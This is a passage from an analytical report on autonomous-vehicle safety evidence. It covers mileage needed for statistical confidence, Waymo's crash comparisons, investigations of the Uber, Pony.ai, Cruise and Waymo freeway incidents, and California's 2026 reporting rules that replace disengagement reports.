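*n* ≥ ln(20) / *h* ≈ 3 / *h*

Kalra and Paddock used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that AVs would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The requirement rises if any death occurs or if the AVs' true advantage is smaller. If their true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, a test would need about 5 billion miles to have about a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

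The human rate for city streets is different. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes in their 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is twice the national figure partly because it counts vehicles, so a fatal crash between two cars appears twice. It is the better match for a fleet's own record, and it lowers the mileage needed:

| Fatal crashes or deaths in the AV record | Miles needed at the national rate of deaths | Miles needed at the urban rate of fatal involvements |
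|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million mark, but that distance is enough only if the record contains no deaths. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference. Its benchmark data include three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. At the urban rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements in fatal crashes over the same distance. Zero or one for Waymo would be significantly fewer by the test above, but two or three would not. The urban rate is only a rough match because Waymo's miles are spread differently across cities and now include Atlanta.

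The company also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations suggest that the software would prevent many deaths, but they cover only crashes that people cause. An AV could cause fatal crashes of a kind that people rarely have, and past human crashes would include few or none of those.

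For more common outcomes, the mileage is already enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference. There were three crashes with serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts 58, and 183 injury crashes, where it predicts 1,024. The remaining doubts about these outcomes concern the choice of benchmark, and more miles won't resolve them.

### Other companies, new cities and freeways

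Almost everything known about driverless crash rates comes from one company, Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes it as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that it is impossible to know how often the other operators' vehicles crash. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a crash rate without mileage. They recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

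Some evidence suggests that crash rates differ between companies even in the same city. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco using figures that Waymo and Cruise had filed with California regulators. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's, while AVs with a safety driver crashed at about the same rate as human drivers. The driverless samples were small, about a million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, and the comparison includes minor crashes. Even so, the results don't support applying Waymo's 68% figure to another company's cars.

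A good record in one city doesn't guarantee a good record in the next. Jang examined this problem for insurers that have to set a price before a fleet arrives. Insurers use a "credibility weight" between 0 and 1 to decide how far to trust a city's own record over the average for all cities. Jang's model covered 648 Waymo crashes and 116 million miles in four cities, with more than 90% of the miles in three of them. It gave the cities' own records weights of only 0.12 to 0.46. Because even these records aren't yet reliable enough to use alone, an estimate for Boston or Denver has to depend heavily on assumptions about how similar the streets are. None of the cities in Waymo's benchmark data has much snow.

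Early results can change, as Waymo's did in Austin. In the IIHS study, Waymo had driven about half a million miles there, and its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles there and, by its own figures, had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The two results use different outcomes and benchmarks, but the early one was based on too few miles to contradict the later one.

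New software raises a similar problem. Waymo's comparisons pool every version it has run without a driver since 2020, and Jang notes that each release can change the risk abruptly. If a new version drives 5 million miles before it is replaced, it would have about three injury crashes at the current average rate. A version twice as dangerous would have about seven, but one with average risk would also have seven or more about 5% of the time by chance. Even a doubling of the risk would therefore be hard to detect from crashes before the version was out of service. Waymo says it relies on separate tests before each release to assess this risk, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

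The comparisons exclude freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the period that IIHS studied, and the company's website still compares only surface streets because its freeway mileage is limited. In the areas IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements happened on interstates and freeways. Freeways have few pedestrians and no left turns across oncoming traffic, so they lack many of the situations where Waymo's advantage is largest. Higher speeds also make collisions more severe, and a car that stops in its lane because it cannot determine how to proceed is in far more danger when traffic is moving at 65 miles per hour than at 25.

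## Investigations of single incidents and fleet-wide failures

Crash rates show how often autonomous vehicles collide, but seldom why. Investigators of a single crash can obtain the sensor recordings, the software's logs and the company's procedures, none of which appeared in California's reports. They have traced some failures to perception and planning, and others to the car's fallback response, the people supervising the car or the company's dealings with regulators.

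### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour with one test driver on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

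| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her, and the software reclassifies her as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The classification changes to "unknown", and the software plans to steer around her |
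| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle again, now fully in the car's path, and holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The test driver takes the wheel, which ends automated driving |

The Uber car's sensors detected the woman in time to stop, when she was about 360 feet away. Hard braking from 44 miles per hour takes roughly 90 feet. The software predicted an object's path from its past movement, but it discarded that history whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change, it treated the woman as a new object with no known direction, although she was walking steadily across the road. It also couldn't classify her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

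Uber had also weakened the car's emergency braking. It switched off Volvo's own system during automated driving, and it programmed its own software to wait one second after recognizing an emergency, to prevent hard braking at false alarms. This delay left the response to the test driver. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its standard braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

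The test driver had been looking down toward her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber's engineers had made the driver the main protection in an emergency. But the company had cut its crews from two people to one the previous autumn, and its managers rarely checked the in-car video that would have shown drivers using phones.

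Under California's rules, Uber would have had to report a crash and probably one manual disengagement, since the driver took the wheel just before impact. Her reaction time, measured from the alert to manual control, would have been 0.18 seconds. By that measure she would have looked exceptionally alert, since the average in California's early reports was 0.85 seconds.

### Pony.ai in Fremont, 2021

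In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car with nobody on board hit a center divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, California. The California State Assembly's briefing quotes a summary of the federal investigation, which traced the crash to rounding errors. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so two calculations of the same quantity can differ slightly. A diagnostic function in Pony.ai's software could wrongly register such a difference as a sign that the car was not where it should be. The automated driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

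Most recorded disengagements show a safeguard catching a problem, but in Pony.ai's case the safeguard caused the problem, because the discrepancy was inconsequential and the car could presumably have kept driving. A self-check makes a car safer only if something else can take control when the car fails the check. A Level 4 system has to provide its own fallback, but Pony.ai's shutdown seems to have disabled the fallback along with the automated driving.

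A test driver might have prevented the crash. At 25 miles per hour a car travels 92 feet in 2.5 seconds, and a driver who reacted in 0.85 seconds would have had more than 1.5 seconds left to steer or brake. With a driver on board, the fault would have occurred just as often but would probably have caused harm much less often.

The routine reports would have contained one automatic disengagement and one single-vehicle crash. A researcher who classified the disengagement by its description might well have called it a localization failure, because the software had reported a position error. The car's position estimate was not the real fault.

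Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles, and NHTSA accepted the remedy. California took away the company's permit and later reinstated it on condition that a safety driver was present, according to the California State Assembly. The state's 2026 rules also address the missing fallback by requiring manufacturers of driverless vehicles to describe how a vehicle would come to a controlled stop if its ADS could neither keep driving nor reach a minimal risk condition.

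### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran into her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent, in an analysis that Cruise published in January 2024, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It also did not recognize that the woman was under the car. Because of these perception errors, the car tried to pull over as a fallback and reached 7.7 miles per hour. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks others and may be hit.

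Cruise's statements to regulators made the consequences worse for the company. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the drag. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to show the whole video but had not described the drag aloud, and that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. On either account, Cruise did not properly tell regulators about the most serious part of the event. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

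Cruise's early crash reports to NHTSA did not mention that its vehicle had dragged the pedestrian, and the company agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A researcher using those reports would have correctly counted the crash as a collision with a pedestrian whom another driver had struck first, but would not have known that the AV then injured her further.

### When to stop, where, and for how long

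Cruise's car failed by moving again after it had briefly reached a minimal risk condition. Two Waymo recalls concern similar failures. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. The second recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view. Like Uber's software, the car seems to have lost track of something it had already recognized.

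Other cars have stopped for too long or in the wrong place. In a January 2023 letter quoted in the California State Assembly's briefing, San Francisco's transportation authority described unplanned stops that blocked traffic for minutes to hours. The stops were concentrated on downtown streets, transit routes and the bicycle network, and at intersections. That August, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections.

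A fallback therefore has to do more than stop the car. A car with a person underneath it should stay where it is, but one blocking a fire station's exit should move. The system has to interpret its surroundings correctly to tell these cases apart, yet it often needs the fallback because it has misinterpreted them. A remote worker can help if the car requests it, but Cruise's car had already begun to pull over because its software had misinterpreted the crash.

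A fixed rule would prevent one error but cause another. If every AV stayed put after a collision until a person had checked it, the car in a crash like Cruise's would not move again after its first stop, but many cars with only scraped bumpers would block a lane. Which rule does less harm depends on how often each situation arises and how quickly somebody can check the car. Neither crash reports nor disengagement reports contained that information.

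### The San Francisco power cut and common-cause failure

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that week that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that responses were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The weakest point was the capacity of the remote staff, since the software recognized the situation well enough to request help.

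Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event makes many units fail together. The average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck in any hour, so on average one car gets stuck per hour. The table compares a fleet whose cars fail independently with one in which a single cause stops every car at once.

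| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars stuck per hour | 1 | 1 |
| Hours in which no car gets stuck | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more get stuck in a given hour | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cars stuck in the worst likely hour of a year | 6 or 7 | 1,000 |

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 runs around the clock and gets stuck once every 1,000 hours on average. If the failures are independent, ten cars would get stuck in the same hour about once in a thousand years. If they all have a shared cause that affects every car at once, the whole fleet would get stuck roughly every six weeks. An annual report that gave only total stops could look the same in both cases.

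Real fleets have both kinds of failure. Reliability engineers call the share of each unit's failures that come from a common cause the "beta factor". If the beta factor in this example were 1%, the whole fleet would stop about once every 100,000 hours, or 11 years. At 10%, it would stop about every 14 months, but the average in both cases would still be one car per hour.

When many cars fail for the same reason, they can also overwhelm the people who are supposed to contain the failures. Waymo's 70 or so remote agents on duty could easily handle one stuck car an hour. If 1,000 cars asked for help at the same moment and each request took 30 seconds, the agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all. By then, the first cars to get an answer might already be waiting at another dark signal. The number of failures and the share that end badly then rise together, so multiplying the usual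 failure rate by the usual chance of harm would underestimate the total harm.

Almost nothing about the power cut would have appeared in the routine reports. Crash reports did not cover stops without a collision, and companies did not have to report disengagements of deployed cars. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV knew about immobilized vehicles only from social media and news reports. The 2026 reporting rules are meant to close this gap. Waymo has since updated its software to handle blackouts better, but changing how cars respond to unlit traffic signals may not help in an earthquake or a mobile network failure, which could also affect every car in a city at once.

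### Waymo's freeway ban, 2026

A shared software fault, like a shared outside event, can cause failures across a fleet. Waymo described one such fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Under certain circumstances, its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognize the zone (a perception failure) or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (a planning failure). Waymo estimated that all 3,871 vehicles covered by the recall had the defect.

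| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cases in Phoenix of cars passing ramp closure signs and entering planned construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates its software, and begins returning to freeways on June 25 |
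| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more cases of cars entering closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo updates its software again |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| November 11 | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files two more recalls |

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) both describe the later recall filing that documents the autumn events. Of the 13 cases in the spring, 12 happened on two days. Independent errors would rarely cluster like that, but many cars with the same software would be expected to fail together when they meet the same closures.

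Waymo's June remedy improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered a zone. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software within two weeks, much faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. But the cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The filings don't show whether the June changes missed part of the original fault or the cars met new kinds of closure.

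Two incidents in November preceded Waymo's ban from California freeways. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

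The DMV imposed the restriction on both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A department spokesperson cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones", where workers and equipment were present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

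Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, though the DMV's order applied only in California. It continued to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). According to Potter, the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but that is hard to accept after a recall over 13 similar cases and another 11 within 40 days.

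The lack of collisions is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, eleven entries in a row would still end without one about 5% of the time. The record is therefore compatible with a risk almost that high as well as with a very low one, and the DMV did not have to wait for a worker to be hit to find out which. Waymo's low average crash rate doesn't settle the question either, because its published comparisons cover only surface streets.

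Neither the crash reports nor the old disengagement reports would have included these 11 cases. The public learned of the pattern from recall filings, the DMV and a video on social media.

The DMV could limit its response to freeways because of a power it had gained in April. Under the earlier rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly. When Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now restrict the roads, hours and weather in which a company's cars operate, limit the size of its fleet, or require a person in the car. Waymo's cars have continued to operate on California's surface streets.

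Rivers reports that Waymo still had no permanent remedy for the freeway defect by November 30. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet, and for now the company is keeping driverless cars off freeways. The ban remains until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

Waymo had responded in a similar way to flooding in the spring. On faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company tightened weather limits and updated maps for 3,791 vehicles as an interim remedy, according to an NHTSA acknowledgment of the recall. Such restrictions can reduce the danger within days, but only by keeping cars out of situations the software still can't handle. They also depend on knowing in advance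 where those situations will arise, which is easier for a planned closure than for a flash flood or a police officer who has just stopped traffic.

### How far the cases can be generalized

A single case proves that a failure is possible but is weak evidence of how often it happens. Cruise estimated in November 2023 that, before it updated its software, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles and had one such crash. From that count alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from one such crash every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million, so Cruise must have based its narrower estimate mostly on its analysis of how the crash happened.

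Whether such an event counts as rare also depends on the size of the fleet. At Waymo's pace of more than four million miles a week, an event that happens once every 100 million miles would happen about twice a year, and one that happens once every 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks.

The investigated cases are not a representative sample either. The California State Assembly counted 927 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA in the year before June 2026, but the DMV had taken action against only two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise, since it first authorized testing. Regulators tend to investigate failures that injure someone, recur or attract attention. If perception errors usually end in a harmless stop and a few end in a severe crash, the investigated cases will mostly be severe crashes. They are therefore a poor basis for estimating what share of failures comes from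 perception, poor supervision or any other cause.

How a failure happened is more likely to apply to other companies' vehicles than how often it happened, though it doesn't apply automatically. Pony.ai's rounding error is evidence only about that company's code, which it has corrected. But any driverless car could in principle shut itself down without a working fallback, so a regulator can ask every company what happens when a diagnostic check gives a false alarm. The Cruise crash suggests testing what a car does when a person is underneath it and the sensors don't show this clearly. An engineer would have to run that test or examine the design of another company's vehicle to find out whether it has the same weakness.

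Investigations can also show whether a repair worked. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes after one software remedy in June and another update in November. In November, NHTSA also began examining whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked, because most of the violations it was investigating happened after the company deployed the update, according to Claims Journal. A recall notice is good evidence that a company has recognized a fault, but only later driving in the same situations can show that the fault is gone.

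## What California collects in place of disengagement reports

Since April 28, 2026, California has required companies to file six kinds of records about their autonomous vehicles in place of disengagement reports. Four are new and cover system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and police notices. The other two cover miles and crashes, and now include vehicles in commercial service as well as test vehicles. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the duties for testing, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out those for commercial service.

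### Who files what, and when

| Record | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, Level 3 only | Failures after which a person took over |
| Immobilized vehicles | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 | Failures to recover, and how long they lasted |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required | Late detection and false alarms |
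| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly | Exposure |
| Crashes | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Harm |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Same | Same | Failures that an officer saw |

Crash reporting under the new rules began immediately, and police could issue notices from July 1. Monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to companies. Most monthly reports are due in the middle of the following month, so the first should have reached the department around September 15.

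The disengagement figures that the California DMV released in February 2026 are almost certainly the last. They end on November 30, 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Companies would have filed the next set by January 1, 2027, but the section of the rules that required it now deals with permit hearings. As a result, neither the old reporting system nor the new one covers test driving from December 1, 2025 to August 25, 2026. For those nearly nine months, companies did not have to report disengagements or system failures, or routinely report their test miles.

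The new reporting sections don't require the DMV to publish anything. Companies also submit a version of their data with confidential business information removed, which the public may be able to obtain under the state's public records law. A vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have required the DMV to publish every report in an open electronic format. The DMV published disengagement reports every year and may do the same with the new records, but it seems not to have released any by early December 2026.

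### System failures

The new rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The definition includes malfunctions in other vehicle systems and situations in which the automated system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". A company testing with a driver must report each time the driver took over in response to such a failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened otherwise.

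Companies no longer have to report takeovers made for safety when nothing malfunctioned. Suppose a test car approaches a pedestrian at 40 miles per hour, and its software, working as designed, wrongly predicts that she will wait. The driver brakes hard and nobody is hurt. Under the old rule, the company had to report a disengagement because the driver had to take control for safety. Under the new rules, it has to report the takeover only if it considers the wrong prediction a malfunction, because the car neither crashed nor got stranded, and hard braking doesn't count when the driver does it.

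Companies could reasonably disagree about whether the new duty covers a necessary takeover from working software. A wrong prediction might count as degraded performance, but the California DMV says the duty covers "safety-critical failures" and not precautionary takeovers. How they decide could affect most of the record, since Fu and colleagues attributed most of the disengagements they studied to systems that worked as built.

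Leaving out precautionary takeovers is reasonable, but the new rule classifies takeovers by their cause, regardless of what they prevented. If a driver has to stop a system from hitting someone even though it has not malfunctioned, the same kind of crash could happen after the company removes the driver.

The reports will also contain less detail about causes. Companies must describe causes in plain language, but the California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* provides only one column for this, with nine numeric codes. If companies enter only the codes, a missed cyclist, a wrong prediction and a frozen program will all appear as code 1, "Software issue", and researchers won't be able to study which part of the software failed. The form adds the time and the coordinates to about ten meters, so researchers can look up the road. It has no field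 for the vehicle's identity or for what happened after the takeover.

Among deployed vehicles, the reporting duty applies only at Level 3, and Mercedes-Benz is the only company with a deployment permit for that level. Makers of privately owned cars don't have to give the date, time or place of a failure, so the public record for deployed cars may contain only a count of failures and codes for their causes.

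### Immobilized vehicles

The immobilization reports cover driverless vehicles. A vehicle counts as immobilized if it stops in an active travel lane, can't continue driving itself, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it, in person or remotely. The company must report how long the vehicle was stopped, what staff tried before a person moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle, interfering with an emergency scene or standing on rail tracks. These are the first routine California reports to include how long a recovery took.

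The definition leaves out many stops that block traffic. If a car waits in a lane for 20 minutes until a remote assistant answers and then drives on by itself, the stop doesn't count, because nobody retrieved or drove the car. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. The new reports might have included only the stops where a person had to move the car. The rules are not entirely consistent here, because they list a remote assistant's command as one way to remove a vehicle from the lane.

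The rule also excludes a car that breaks down but reaches the curb. That makes sense for counting blocked lanes, but it means the state learns about driverless cars' failed recoveries and not their successful ones, so the reports can't show how well the cars handle failures. Suppose one company's cars fail 100 times and another's fail 20 times, and each company's cars get stuck in the road after 10 of those failures. Both companies report 10 immobilizations, although the first company's cars recovered from 90% of their failures and the second's from half.

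Companies must also state whether several of their vehicles were stuck at the same time within 50 meters of one another. This answer would identify a cluster at one intersection but not a shared fault that stops cars a few blocks apart. Researchers could still use the times and coordinates to find a citywide failure if the DMV publishes them.

### Hard braking

A company testing AVs must report when the automated driving system brakes hard enough to meet all of these conditions:

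- the car loses at least 3 meters per second of speed (6.7 miles per hour)
- it slows at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least 0.5 seconds
- the posted speed limit is 35 miles per hour or higher

At a constant deceleration of *a* meters per second squared, a car takes 3/*a* seconds to lose 3 meters per second of speed. It therefore has to brake for 3/*a* seconds or 0.5 seconds, whichever is longer. That is about 0.6 seconds just above the minimum deceleration, and 0.5 seconds at 6 meters per second squared or more.

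| Deceleration and duration | Speed lost | Speed limit | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 m/s² for 0.5 s | 2.75 m/s | 40 mph | No, too little speed lost |
| 6 m/s² for 0.5 s | 3 m/s | 40 mph | Yes |
| 8 m/s² for 0.4 s | 3.2 m/s | 40 mph | No, too brief |
| 4.5 m/s² for 4 s | 18 m/s | 45 mph | No, too gentle |
| 7 m/s² for 2 s | 14 m/s | 35 mph | Yes |
| 7 m/s² for 1.6 s | 11.2 m/s | 25 mph | No, speed limit too low |

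The wording leaves unclear whether gentler braking just before or after the half second counts toward the 3 meters per second. If it does, the first case becomes reportable. The last case is an emergency stop from 25 miles per hour to a standstill.

Hard braking can be a mistake or exactly what the situation required, so a simple count is hard to interpret. The details help more. Companies must report what object the system braked for, if it recognized one, along with the distance to it (*s*) and the speed at which the car was closing on it (*c*). If the object keeps a steady speed, the least constant deceleration that avoids contact is

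*c*² / 2*s*

A car closing at 15 meters per second on an object 45 meters away needs to brake at only 2.5 meters per second squared to avoid hitting it, so braking at 7 would suggest an overreaction. If the object is 16 meters away, the car needs to brake at 7, which suggests that the system detected the object late or that the object appeared suddenly. An entry with no recognized object may be a false alarm.

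This information could help explain why other drivers so often hit AVs from behind. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of AV crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also describes a federal investigation of Cruise over inappropriate hard braking, which NHTSA closed in August 2024 after a software recall.

The 35-mile-per-hour threshold excludes much of the driving in which such crashes occur. Of the 736 AV crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 504 (68%) happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less. The threshold presumably keeps the number of reports manageable, since city traffic involves many abrupt stops. But a lower threshold with a stricter braking criterion could also have kept the number manageable while covering the streets where robotaxis mostly operate.

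The requirement also ends when a vehicle moves from testing to deployment. A company applying for a deployment permit must give the DMV a record of its hard-braking events from the previous 12 months. After granting the permit, the DMV receives no routine braking data from the commercial service, even though new software could change how the cars brake.

### Miles and crashes

Companies must now report the miles that each deployed vehicle drives in autonomous mode, a figure most had not released. If the DMV publishes the new figures, researchers will be able to calculate crashes and immobilizations per million miles for every deployed fleet in the state, though they will still depend on the companies for the mileage.

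The rules don't require companies to divide miles by city, road type or time of day, which limits how well researchers can compare AVs with human drivers in similar conditions. Without that breakdown, trends in crash rates could also be misleading. Suppose a fleet does a quarter of its driving on freeways, where it has one crash per million miles, and the rest on other roads, where it has four. Its overall rate is 3.25 crashes per million miles. If the state bars it from freeways, the rate rises to 4, even though the cars drive no worse. Waymo's reports for the end of 2026 could show a change of this kind.

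Some of the new data will come from driving outside California, which the disengagement reports never covered. Truck makers must complete 500,000 test miles at each stage. They may drive up to 400,000 of those miles in other states, provided they submit the reports California requires for that driving.

The DMV has adopted the federal crash report and its deadlines. Companies with any type of permit must give the department the full report, even if the federal government rescinds the order requiring it. The DMV may also request up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that these duties overlap with existing federal ones and that the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies have not changed.

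Using the federal report adds deployed vehicles to California's crash record. It also leaves out some minor test-vehicle bumps that the state's old rule covered, because they fall below the federal thresholds. A fall in reported test-vehicle crashes after April 2026 may therefore come partly from the change in rules.

### Police notices

A police officer who sees an AV apparently break a traffic law may now issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the company. The notice lists the alleged violation, time, place, license plate, and confirmation that the automation was engaged. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving appeared dangerous.

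This is the only one of the six records that someone outside the company initiates. It can reveal failures that the software never detected, such as an illegal turn that the car completed without trouble. But it can't measure how often such failures happen. Officers see a small share of driving and don't have to write a notice, so a city where police watch AVs closely may produce more notices than one where AVs drive worse.

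The California State Assembly, in its briefing for the June 2026 hearing, pointed out that the notices carry no specified penalty. It also objected that police don't have to send the DMV a copy and have no clear way to check that the company did. The final text partly addresses the second objection by requiring officers who issue a notice without stopping the car to send copies to both the DMV and the company. After a traffic stop, the DMV still depends on the company to send it the notice.

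Some dangerous behavior may not appear in any routine report. A deployed car that drives between cones into a closed freeway lane, as Waymo's cars did in 2026, triggers no report unless it crashes, gets stuck or receives a notice. The DMV can also request information about such an incident and all others like it, and can base the request on a credible report from another agency or the public. The answers can give the DMV far more information than a monthly count, but the rules don't require it to publish them.

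### The argument over the new measures

The change from disengagements to system failures came late in the rulemaking. The DMV issued a first draft in August 2024 and formally proposed the rules in April 2025. The April proposal defined a system failure only in the article on deployment. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters supported reporting system failures instead of disengagements, and the department added the definition to the testing rules in the December 2025 revision.

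Those commenters argued that disengagement reporting could be burdensome and could produce too many reports of routine events with no bearing on safety. The California DMV agreed, writing that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". That objection is fair for the annual totals, but researchers learned a good deal about perception and planning errors from the individual entries. The department could have kept the reports of necessary takeovers and dropped those of precautionary ones.

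The new rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. San Francisco's transportation agency, the SFMTA, asked the DMV to require monthly figures on how many calls met that standard and how many took longer than one or two minutes, but the final rules don't require them. During the power cut, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Without regular figures, the public may learn about similar delays only after another emergency.

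Companies' public reactions were mild. Aurora welcomed a route to testing trucks in California, and Waymo was still reviewing the final rules, according to KGO-TV's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). The State Assembly's briefing cites a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in which 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Reporting rules don't set such requirements, but the DMV can use the data when it decides whether to restrict a fleet.

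### The break in the record since 2014

Counts of system failures can't be treated as a continuation of the disengagement counts that began in 2014. If companies had reported only the 14% of disengagements that Fu and colleagues attributed to faults, the average distance between reported events would have risen sevenfold with no change in the cars. Anyone who combines the old and new figures in one series could mistake the change in reporting for an improvement in the cars.

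Researchers could correct for the change by picking out the malfunctions in the old descriptions, but these are often too vague to classify, and companies may apply the new definition differently than the researchers do. Companies don't have to report system failures from driverless testing, so the driverless part of the series has no successor.

If companies had filed both kinds of report for a year, the DMV could have compared the two measures for each company. Some companies probably still have the records for early 2026, since the old rule required them to keep disengagement data until its repeal in April. The DMV could ask them to apply the new definition to those months, which would give a rough conversion between the measures for the companies that cooperated.
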